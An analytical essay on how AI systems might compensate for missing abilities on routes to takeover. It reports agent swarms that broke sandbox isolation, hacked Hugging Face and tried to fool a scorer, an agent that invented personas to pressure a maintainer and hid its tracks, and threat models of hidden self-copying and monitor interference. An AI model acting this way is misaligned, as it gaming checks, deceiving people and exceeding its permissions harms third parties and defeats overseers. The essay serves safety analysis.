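Copies of an AI can make up for a low success rate. If one attempt has a 1% chance of working, 700 independent attempts have a 99.9% chance that at least one works. Copies can also specialise, and they can gather information by trying things that would be too risky for a lone agent.

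Repeated attempts don't help with something the model can never do. Copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, so 700 attempts may be closer to one attempt repeated than to 700 independent ones. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Patel describes agents that share a model, a prompt and a context as "like one guy". He was explaining why none of them reported the others, so this similarity may also make copies less likely than human accomplices to report each other.

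Failed attempts can also give the plan away. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 1% chance of alerting the defenders, the first success comes before the first alert only about half the time. Running more copies of the AI makes both happen sooner but does not improve those odds. The copies also need computing power, which someone has to supply.

### Written records and speed

Notes can help an agent remember its own work, and they can also let another agent continue that work, even if the first has stopped running. A series of short runs can therefore carry out a long project. But notes pass on mistakes along with discoveries, and anyone who finds them can read, alter or delete the plan.

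Speed can partly replace the ability to adapt. A system that finishes before its opponents respond does not have to learn from their response. But it can speed up only the parts of a plan that it does itself. Suppose a plan takes 100 days: 90 days of thinking and computer work, and 10 days of waiting for people and deliveries. If the system does its own part 100 times as fast, the whole plan takes 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 days, which is only about nine times as fast.

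One substitute can therefore interfere with another. A system that hires people because it has no hands has to slow down to their pace. One that uses hundreds of copies to make up for its lack of skill is easier to notice and loses some of the time its speed had gained.

### What a system needs in order to use a substitute

A system first has to realise that it needs help. When Claude Fable 5.2 turned Auden's reading list into a joyless course, it could fix the problem within minutes, but only after Mollick had noticed it. A system with that weakness might never think to hire an adviser, even if it had the money for an excellent one.

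An AI that delegates a job has to explain it, divide it up, check the results and deal with people who do it badly. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* counts delegation and coalition building among the skills that would make an agent strategically superhuman. The essay dismisses the ability to solve a Rubik's Cube because an agent could delegate it, but the agent would still have to be able to delegate. A severe weakness at delegation would close off far more routes to takeover than the lack of any single skill that someone else could supply.

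Judging whom to trust is probably the hardest of these abilities to replace. A system could hire an expert on people, but it would have to decide whether to trust the expert. Some practices reduce the judgement it needs, such as paying only on delivery, giving each helper a small job, or using digital signatures to confirm who sent a message. These protect against bad work and impostors, but much less against a capable helper who works well for six months and then goes to the police.

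### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents used several of these substitutes together. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, intending to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Between the evening of July 8 and the end of July 13, they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). About 95% of these agents were copies of one unreleased research model.

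Most of the agents on the message board had tasks that turned out to be impossible. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read that an automated scorer would also check how they got the answer, so they spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer.

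The agents divided up the work. One agent handed out about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that took them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had received work that began with this coordinator. The agents also developed rules for pausing or vetoing each other's plans. In one case, the agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored the file from its own copy, and the first agent thanked it after returning.

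Some agents risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could help only the other agents. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left and sometimes pressured them heavily. But the agent that first proposed one type of experiment backed out when its own turn came because it decided the risk was too high for such a small benefit.

Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They also say it is hard to know how difficult these milestones were, or how much of the coordination was a distraction. They warn that the AI agents they relied on may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

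### Which gaps the agents made up for

| Supposed gap | What happened | Did substitutes make up for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained joint work | Hundreds of agents shared projects for several days | Largely, despite clashes |
| Memory across separate runs | Agents passed on notes, and later agents used them | Partly, over days |
| Working out what the goal requires | The group tried to defeat a check that did not exist | No |
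| Judging whom to trust | Agents often followed orders from agents they did not know | Mostly not |
| Holding out against defenders | Most leading agents had stopped before Hugging Face cut off access | Barely tested |
| Deceiving people over a long period | Agents rarely thought about people | Not tested |
| Getting computing power | OpenAI supplied it | Not tested |
| Physical work | The attack did not need any | Not tested |

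The evidence is strongest for joint work. By mid-July it was no longer safe to assume, as a critic could have in June, that AI agents work alone and lose track of a project when a run ends, at least for several-day projects done entirely on computers.

The agents' memory was more fragile. About ten hours after the message board began, the agent that started it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher and one of the three investigators, says in the podcast that agents running on a different model found the board on July 19 and completed a project that the first group had failed to finish. But OpenAI had accidentally erased an earlier message board on July 6 when it rebuilt the service the agents were using. The agents had a new board within days, but they had lost everything on the old one. These events don't show that notes would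 be enough for a year of work.

The agents' biggest mistake was misjudging what they needed to pass. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had got their answers, so they could have passed on the first night. OpenAI says none of their later work improved their scores. With 1,200 agents on the board, the false belief spread instead of being corrected. No agent may have been able to test it without submitting an answer and ending its own run, but the episode still shows that adding copies doesn't necessarily add judgement.

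The agents also trusted each other too easily. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Others ignored requests to pause, or allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan. A few refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical.

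The agents did not have to find computing power, because OpenAI had started every one of them and given each a budget. Cotra thinks they lacked the permissions to launch more copies during the period she studied. They also faced little opposition. A large share of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped early on July 12 for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day. One of the remaining agents assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait. As evidence on the other side, Patel notes that the agents had set up programs that restarted themselves, and that Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its core computer clusters.

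### Deceiving a person

Another incident that month provides some evidence about deception. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave AI agents internet access and turned off some of their safeguards for a hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* says the agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) counts 19 actions aimed at hacking third parties.

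In one case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to put pressure on one of them. The technology site TechSpot reports that one invented person insisted the code was safe and another backed up the claim. When challenged, the agent edited a fake bug report to hide what it had done. It also left messages and instructions that later agents found and followed, so written records again connected separate runs.

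The maintainer refused the code, so one careful person was enough to stop this attempt. Someone else might have accepted the code, and an agent can approach many people. The agent may also have thought it was in a fictional scenario. According to Axios, the testers weren't yet sure when it understood that its actions were real.

This is good evidence that AI agents will sometimes try to deceive people without anyone asking them to, but weak evidence that they could keep up a deception for months against people looking for it, as some routes to takeover would require.

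### How close this was to takeover

Cotra wrote in August that, compared with the cheating that AI agents were doing six months earlier, the Hugging Face incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The route she had in mind begins inside an AI company, where agents would first set up copies of themselves without the company's knowledge. Those copies would recruit newer models as the company trained them, and interfere with the monitoring that might reveal them. Meanwhile the company would hand more and more of its work to AI systems, and governments and armed forces would come to depend on them. In the podcast she says that the first step may already be possible, and will quite likely become so within six months unless security improves dramatically. She did not predict a takeover within six months.

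This route depends heavily on substitutes. The company would supply the computing power, newer models would supply abilities that the first agents lacked, and people would hand over much of the power voluntarily. The agents would still have to stay hidden, which the July agents did not try to do. Cotra calls their lack of interest in people one of the most comforting facts about the incident, but suspects that it was fragile. She thinks that if they had read that humans would check their work, they would probably have put the same effort into fooling humans. That is plausible, since the same models can discuss people's feelings and relationships with some skill, but nobody has tested it, and OpenAI has deactivated the main model involved.

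"More than halfway" is also hard to interpret. Cotra was describing how far the agents' behaviour had changed in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. How much is left depends on which requirements remain, and the last one could take two months or ten years to meet.

Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, by contrast, attributes the incident to a failure of safeguards and does not treat it as a sign that rogue AI agents are about to take over. OpenAI's findings partly support this. The company had not applied the protections it uses for public products, and in later tests the instructions and software from ChatGPT made the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI also says its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. OpenAI still calls the incident a "warning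 shot".

Some people think "rogue" is the wrong word. They think the agents were trying very hard to pass the test OpenAI had given them, and that sending messages or hiding evidence helped them do that. This fits most of what the investigators found, but it fits less well with the agents that stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group. One of them observed that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

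Whether such agents should be called rogue matters for predicting what they would do next. An agent that only wants to pass a test has little reason to want control of the world, but one that wants its group to keep growing might want it. The label matters much less for judging what the agents were able to do, which included working together for days and breaking into another company's systems.

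## AI research as a way to gain the missing abilities

The most far-reaching way for an AI system to make up for a missing ability is to help build a successor that has it. If the system can help build successors, a missing ability would prevent a takeover only if AI research also required that ability or could not produce a successor that had it.

In the notation used earlier for routes, let A be the set of things that AI research requires. If A ⊆ S, the system can help build a successor with a different set, S′, and the danger depends on whether S′ includes everything that some route requires (Rᵢ ⊆ S′). Suppose every route requires political skill and today's best system has none. That is a blocking gap, but if AI research doesn't require political skill, the gap may last only until the successor arrives.

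AI companies are trying to build better models, so they supply the computing power, the data, and people to do whatever the AI can't. The first system therefore doesn't have to want power, and nobody has to deceive anyone. The danger comes later, if people cannot control the successor. A system that wanted power for itself would also have to make its successor want the same things.

AI research might not provide some of the missing abilities. Toner suspects that good advice on building chemical instruments takes decades of tinkering. If so, better algorithms may not be enough to produce it.

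### The work that AI research involves

AI research involves at least four kinds of work, and a different weakness would hold back each of them.

| Work | Example | Weaknesses that would slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Turning a described idea into a working training program | Losing track of a large program |
| Running experiments | Launching a training run, finding faults, analysing the results | Careless testing, not noticing its own errors |
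| Choosing experiments | Deciding which of fifty ideas deserves scarce computing power | Poor judgement, not learning from earlier results |
| Inventing new methods | Thinking of something like the transformer | Being unable to form new concepts and build on them |

The table does not include dexterity, charm or skill at deception. Building more chips and data centres would require factories and construction crews, but people can improve algorithms on the machines they already have.

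AI is strongest at writing code. The Decoder reports that Claude now writes over 90% of Anthropic's code. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time at some software engineering (SWE) tasks that would take people years or even decades, provided that the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas.

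The evidence on running experiments is more mixed. METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning task with five key insights to find. The model found four, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to think of, build and test what the model had found. But the model tested its hypotheses too little, drew overconfident conclusions and was poor at judging ideas.

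To measure how well Claude chooses experiments, Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and asked the model for the next step. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If the score counts agreement, as that wording suggests, Claude would lower its score by having a better idea than the researcher. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, ordinary users still usually decided what to do and Claude usually decided how, though some users may prefer to work that way.

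AI looks weakest at inventing methods. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that depend on judgement. In one of them, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Designing a test is much easier than inventing the transformer, so this is a bad sign for AI's ability to invent methods. But METR's staff design tests for a living, so their standards may be high.

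### One last deficit

A research project needs all four kinds of work, so the slowest limits its pace. Suppose people once spent a quarter of their time on each, and AI now does the first three 100 times as fast. A project then takes 0.25 + 0.75/100 = 0.2575 of its original time, so it runs about 3.9 times as fast. If AI becomes equally fast at the fourth, inventing methods, the whole project runs 100 times as fast.

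Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan debated how fast AI could advance in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025). Cotra suggested that only one or two central weaknesses might be holding AI systems below human level: they were bad at noticing and correcting their own errors, and they needed huge amounts of data to learn. Once they reached human level in those areas, many of their other failures might disappear too, and their jagged profile of abilities could become smooth "all at once". Narayanan counted about half a dozen separate barriers and thought slow progress was most likely, though he agreed that it didn't logically have to be slow.

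The sudden jump would be smaller if part of the delay came from waiting for computers to finish experiments, because better AI might not shorten that wait. The jump could still be large, and it could follow an improvement that looked minor on most tests.

### Why accumulating insights matters more here

Building up a field's insights over a year may be unnecessary for most direct attacks, but it is much of what researchers do. A system that lacks this ability can't simply use research to gain the other missing abilities that a takeover needs. Proponents of the critical-path argument have to show that the research doesn't need this ability either.

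An AI company can supply much of the long-term learning that its models lack. Its staff remember what failed last year, its code preserves what worked, and each new model trains on data that includes the previous model's discoveries. Suppose that building an AI that learns as people do takes twelve new ideas, each depending on the one before, and that a model can come up with only three before it needs retraining. Four generations of models would be enough. That would take a year if each generation took three months, or about a month if each took a week.

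Errors could build up during the research, but researchers can check many ideas by training a model and measuring whether it improved. This check is weaker for ideas that improve only very large models, because testing them is slow and expensive.

An escaped system would have to do the research without the company's staff, records or computing power, so the missing ability would hold it back much more than it would a system still inside the company.

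### How much of the research AI already does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision. Anthropic based the estimate on its own models' ratings of the work, and those models may overlook the same things that Claude does.

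AI's share of the work can also rise without research getting much faster. A reader of Redwood Research's blog objected to measures of this kind because access to AI changes what work a company does. If cheap AI labour leads researchers to run a thousand minor analyses they would once have skipped, that share goes up, but the company may learn little from the analyses.

Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The extrapolation appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI. The dates depend heavily on the shape of the growth curve, which can't be determined from only two measurements. If the share of the work that Claude leads keeps rising by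 about four percentage points a month, it will reach half in February 2027 and all of it a year later. If the share follows an S-shaped curve, as the spread of a new technology often does, it passed half in October 2026.

The most important outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They found that Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

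Those figures measure how fast models improved from all causes. METR guesses, with what it calls substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

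In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version was less reassuring. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2 and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

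### What a doubling means for researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) derives this step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If the growth in computing power has not sped up, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
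2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace grows with the square root of labour, so researchers need to be roughly four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it was making them faster. The tools are far better now, but in a later attempt at such a trial, developers' reluctance to work without AI affected which tasks they put forward. METR (2026) quotes some who dreaded doing a task without it.

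Karthik Tadepalli thinks METR gives AI too much of the credit. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power that Anthropic uses to train its models, but companies also use computing power to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

Doubling progress through labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour (2^(1/0.55)). If computing power for research doubles too, twice as much labour is enough. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once this is included.

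If Tadepalli is right, AI's skill matters less on this route than METR's figure suggests, and access to computing power matters more. That would make the route easier to close, since people can restrict computing power much more easily than they can remove a skill.

### Results on benchmarks and on real work

METR's time horizons also suggest fast progress. The Next Web reports that they now double about every four months, down from seven. At that pace, a model with a 16-hour horizon in March 2026 would be followed by one with a 2,000-hour horizon by July 2028, almost two years earlier than the slower trend implies. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either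 way.

However, the same proportional increase in time horizon may be harder for longer tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart therefore doesn't mean that task difficulty is rising steadily.

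In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a more damaging comparison between the horizons that people extrapolate from benchmarks and data that OpenAI and Google released on their internal use of AI. For the best models on September 1, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. According to Naam, this is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for real work and 177 times Google's, which would make the real horizons about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compares similar models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

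That is good evidence that benchmark results overstate how well AI handles messy research, but weaker evidence that AI can't speed research up. Researchers can still give AI the jobs it does well, check the results, and discard the failures. We also can't infer much about Anthropic from Naam's comparison, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data and its models may be ahead.

### Whether the improvement would feed on itself

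Experts disagree about what AI's growing role in AI research will lead to. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, describes some observers who see this role as evidence that full automation is coming and may bring rapid acceleration, and others who see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is in the first camp. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), he gives at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. Redwood Research's post puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the same date at a bit below 30%, roughly double the previous estimate. According to a commenter on the newsletter Interconnects, *AI 2027* argues that once AI can do all the programming, people working without its help might need about five more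 years to build AI that can do all the research. If AI programmers made that work five times as fast, it would take one year.

Full automation of AI research would not be enough to keep progress accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. This loop must be strong enough to speed itself up even if computing power stays fixed. Suppose one round of research raises a model's score by 10 points. If each round's gain is 1.2 times the last, the next gains are 12 and 14.4, and progress accelerates. If each gain is 0.8 times the last, the gains shrink and never total more than 50 points.

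Davidson thinks METR's findings strengthen the first stage a lot. They are also evidence against some economists' view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra computing power. But computing power could still become a bottleneck later, and some algorithms may only work, or only have a visible benefit, at larger scales. He now thinks an explosion is more likely, but "far from inevitable". Even without one, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

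Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers two obstacles to such an explosion. A fixed stock of computers can run only so many experiments, and training each new generation may take months. Better algorithms could ease both by reducing the compute that experiments and training runs need, so neither obstacle is clearly decisive. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis of bottlenecks, however, which gives sceptics of rapid AI progress less reason to accept the finding.

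The sceptics' strongest argument is that current methods will speed up research without producing the new ideas it needs. A company might write code ten times as fast and try every promising variation on its existing methods, yet find that none of them gives a model good judgement or the ability to learn from a year of work. Progress would then stall until someone had an idea that the AI could not supply. The failure of the AI-designed tests fits this view. The mathematical results of 2026 fit it less well, because many people had also expected AI to lack the ideas needed for those problems.

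### Christiano's scenario

Christiano's November 2026 scenario depends on this feedback loop. As AI does more of the work of developing AI, the amount and quality of research labour increase rapidly. This leads to an intelligence explosion, and at some point during it people lose control of the systems they are producing. Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and Patel describes such a system as powerful enough to overthrow a government.

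Slowing down might be hard even after people saw the danger. Christiano thinks AI companies' security is too weak to stop others from stealing a very powerful system or the methods for building it, so a company that paused could lose its lead to a thief. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can keep those algorithms secure. He also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and hopes AI systems will find a better one during the explosion.

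His one-in-three figure is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, and his estimate for takeover itself is much lower. But the recent record does not suggest that well-informed people always overestimate AI progress. Mowshowitz quotes Christiano saying that AI has moved faster than expected, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

This scenario matters to the critical-path argument because it requires so few abilities of today's models. They only need to be good enough at AI research, as long as a company keeps giving them computing power and building what they design. They don't need political skill, robots, or a long record of deceiving people. A different system, the final one, would need much more.

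### Training in a data centre

Christiano holds that people could have very little chance of competing with that final system even if it had done all its training inside a data centre. There, an AI system can write and run programs, play games, work in simulated offices, and negotiate with copies of itself, all millions of times over. If this practice makes it good at learning in general, it can learn what it needs about the outside world after it gets there.

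Cotra described how that could work in her debate with Narayanan. Ten million attempts at video games might teach a system so much about learning that it would then need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work to become a lawyer or an engineer. A company that could collect 1,000 such examples a day would have enough in 10 days, whereas collecting ten million would take 27 years.

Narayanan doubts that skills carry over so well. He thinks AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, and that this limits how fast it can progress. Developers have to wait for failures to occur, and people don't like being test subjects for a system that still makes mistakes. Mistakes also do more harm in some jobs than in others. A tool that writes research reports can get something wrong without much harm, but a shopping agent that does so can waste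 its user's money.

He ran a small test of this on each new model, asking it to play rock-paper-scissors and letting it go first. He could see its move, so he won every time. When he asked why he was so good, a model would say something like he must be skilled at reading robot minds. It knew the rules but hadn't grasped that taking turns in a chat ruins the game. These models were from early 2025 or before, so the example illustrates the kind of failure he means but is weak evidence about current systems.

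Both of them named evidence that would help settle the matter. Narayanan said he would be impressed if developers worked mostly in a laboratory to produce any real-world skill, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. He would also change many of his views if records from inside AI companies showed AI systems working at the level of team leaders and handling large sums of money. Anthropic's 26% is a step in that direction, but METR's finding that AI still can't do the most important work alone is a reason for him to wait before changing his views.

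The speed limit seems weakest for AI research. Its tasks are programs and experiments that already run inside data centres, so AI can learn from real results without waiting for the public. Cotra worries that companies will concentrate on this research and leave products such as personal assistants until later, when better AI will make them easy to build. The rest of the world would then see little change until very capable systems arrived.

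She also pointed out that Narayanan was asking how long AI would take to change every job, whereas she was asking where the first explosive consequences would appear. The answer to his question depends on the slowest adopters, such as hospitals and law courts. Her question is the relevant one here because a takeover needs only one workable route, and slow adoption by hospitals would not prevent it.

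Narayanan's argument is much stronger when applied to what happens after the research, and there it supports Sutton and Javed's objection that no simulator captures the whole world. A system that tried to take over might not get a second attempt. It could reduce that problem by first learning from ordinary work, which companies would gladly give it, but the time it spent in contact with the world would give people a chance to notice what it was like.

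### Byrnes and a different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes agrees with the sceptics that language models will stall, but he is more worried than most of them. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that someone will discover a different type of learning algorithm, closer to the human brain's, which will go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence very quickly. "Foom" is an old nickname for such a leap.

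Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Evolution produced one basic design, small enough to specify in the human genome, and people with that design invented farming, science and rockets without any change to it. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet. He thinks language models lack it, and that companies make up for this with vast amounts of computing power and engineering.

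He guesses that once the new approach does anything impressive, it will need 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence, compared with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*. Thirty people could do 30 person-years of work in a year, or in about five weeks if AI made them ten times as productive. He also thinks that a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train a human-level system. If so, tens of thousands of people and organisations could build such a system, and watching the largest data centres would help only a little.

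On this view, the gaps in today's AI don't matter because the dangerous system won't have them. Byrnes illustrates this with robotics. Economists expect people to do the research that makes robots work, and most people who expect superintelligence from language models think AI will do it. Byrnes thinks the research won't be needed, because the new AI will be able to learn to control a robot by itself, as a person can within a few hours.

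Byrnes argues that such a powerful algorithm could still be undiscovered, because simple ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, sometimes go unnoticed for a long time. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove despite a $1 million prize. That example became awkward for him when an AI-assisted proof arrived in November 2026, because he had expected language models to be no more than helpful tools in finding the new approach, like earlier research software. If they can help solve problems of that kind, they may contribute more to the discovery than he thought, although he says that even this would hardly matter to him, because he is concerned with what happens after the discovery.

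The brain is good evidence that an algorithm of this kind can exist, but much weaker evidence that the last stage of research would take 30 person-years, since a short design can still be very hard to get right. An adult who learns to steer a robot in an afternoon has decades of experience moving things around, which a newly built system would lack. The system might gain that experience faster than a child does, but Narayanan's speed limit could apply to it too.

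If Byrnes is right, AI could still be dangerous even if sceptics are correct about every limit of language models. The tests that METR and the companies run on those models would give little warning, because the dangerous system would be a different kind of AI. In 2025 he guessed that it would probably take 5 to 25 years to arrive.

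## Whether unreliability would stop a long plan

An AI system could hire people to do physical work it does badly, and an AI company can make up for much of a model's poor memory. Unreliability is harder to make up for. The best AI systems do very hard things some of the time, but a takeover seems to require getting a great many things right in a row. If every route to a takeover requires that, unreliability would be enough to stop one.

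Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, applies this argument to four routes. In the first, AI systems become indispensable to government officials and use that position to take control. In the second, an AI runs a criminal enterprise for months or years without getting caught. In the third, AI systems behave well for a long time, then turn on people once robots no longer need human supply chains. In the fourth, they compromise every computer on Earth at once. Skorburg had thought that blocking one route would leave the others open. After looking more closely, he concluded that all four need AI reliable enough to "pull it off", and that today's AI is not that reliable.

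The first half of that conclusion, taken literally, is almost true by definition, since any AI that took over would have been reliable enough to do so. The useful claim is that every route to takeover needs more reliability than AI systems now have. The amount needed surely varies, since hiding for years without a slip demands much more reliability than keeping the trust of a minister who forgives some bad advice.

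Unreliability also protects people by making them cautious. Skorburg cites a survey of teams that build AI agents, in which 68% of the deployed agents that the researchers could measure took at most ten steps before a person intervened. An agent supervised this closely has little chance to carry out a long plan of its own, but people will probably supervise agents less closely as the agents improve.

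Skorburg says the gap between capability and reliability protects people "for now". He uses Waymo, the driverless taxi company, to show how such a gap can close. Waymo began in a marked-off area of suburban Phoenix with new roads and sunny weather, where its cars were reliable enough to drive and could collect the data the company needed to handle harder places. By June 2026 they had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Skorburg expects most routes to reliable AI to involve rebuilding people's work around what AI can do. He fears this more than a rebellion, because people may be unable to reverse it.

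### How researchers measure reliability

Much of Skorburg's evidence comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The paper's twelve metrics cover four dimensions of reliability, which the researchers took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

- Consistency: whether an agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
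- Robustness: whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user rewords the request.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its success rate, and whether it is more confident when it is right.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, and how much harm that does.

If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Succeeding every time gives 1, succeeding four times out of five gives 0.36, and succeeding half the time gives 0.

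Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models did 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Each model tried each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and gave tools a 20% chance of failing.

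Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Models coped well with broken tools, but some did worse when a request was reworded. Their confidence came much closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA they got no better at telling their successes from their failures. Recent models broke rules less often, but GPT-5.5 still committed medium- or high-severity violations on 6% of tasks and Opus 4.7 on 12%, according to Nathan Witkin's essay *AI's Reliability Gap*.

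These results are weaker evidence against a takeover than they may seem. An agent that fails every time has perfect outcome consistency. If its successor succeeds half the time, the score falls from 1 to 0, although the successor is more useful and more dangerous. So agents' chance of completing a long plan can grow fast while their consistency score stays flat. On the other hand, Rabanser and colleagues did not test agents against deliberate attacks, and a system attempting a takeover would face opponents.

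### Later tests

Several newer tests report how often a model succeeds on every one of several attempts. The first two rows below come from Witkin's survey of benchmarks, and the third comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released in November.

| Test | Models | Right on one attempt | Right every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tax work | GPT-5.5 Pro | 78% | 29% (five attempts) |
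| Customer support at a bank | GPT-5.5 | 37% | 21% (four attempts) |
| Easy questions, such as counting the mugs that have no steam | top five of 18 | 96–98% | 80.5–92.4% (four attempts across related questions) |

The first two rows show different kinds of unreliability. If a model had the same 78% chance of success on every tax task, and its errors were independent, it would succeed five times in a row on 29% of the tasks (0.78⁵), which is what the testers found. The same calculation for four successes in a row on the bank tasks gives about 2% (0.37⁴), but the actual figure is 21%. The model must do some of the bank tasks reliably and fail at others nearly every time. Such a model could still carry out a long plan if the plan consisted of tasks it did reliably and it could identify those tasks.

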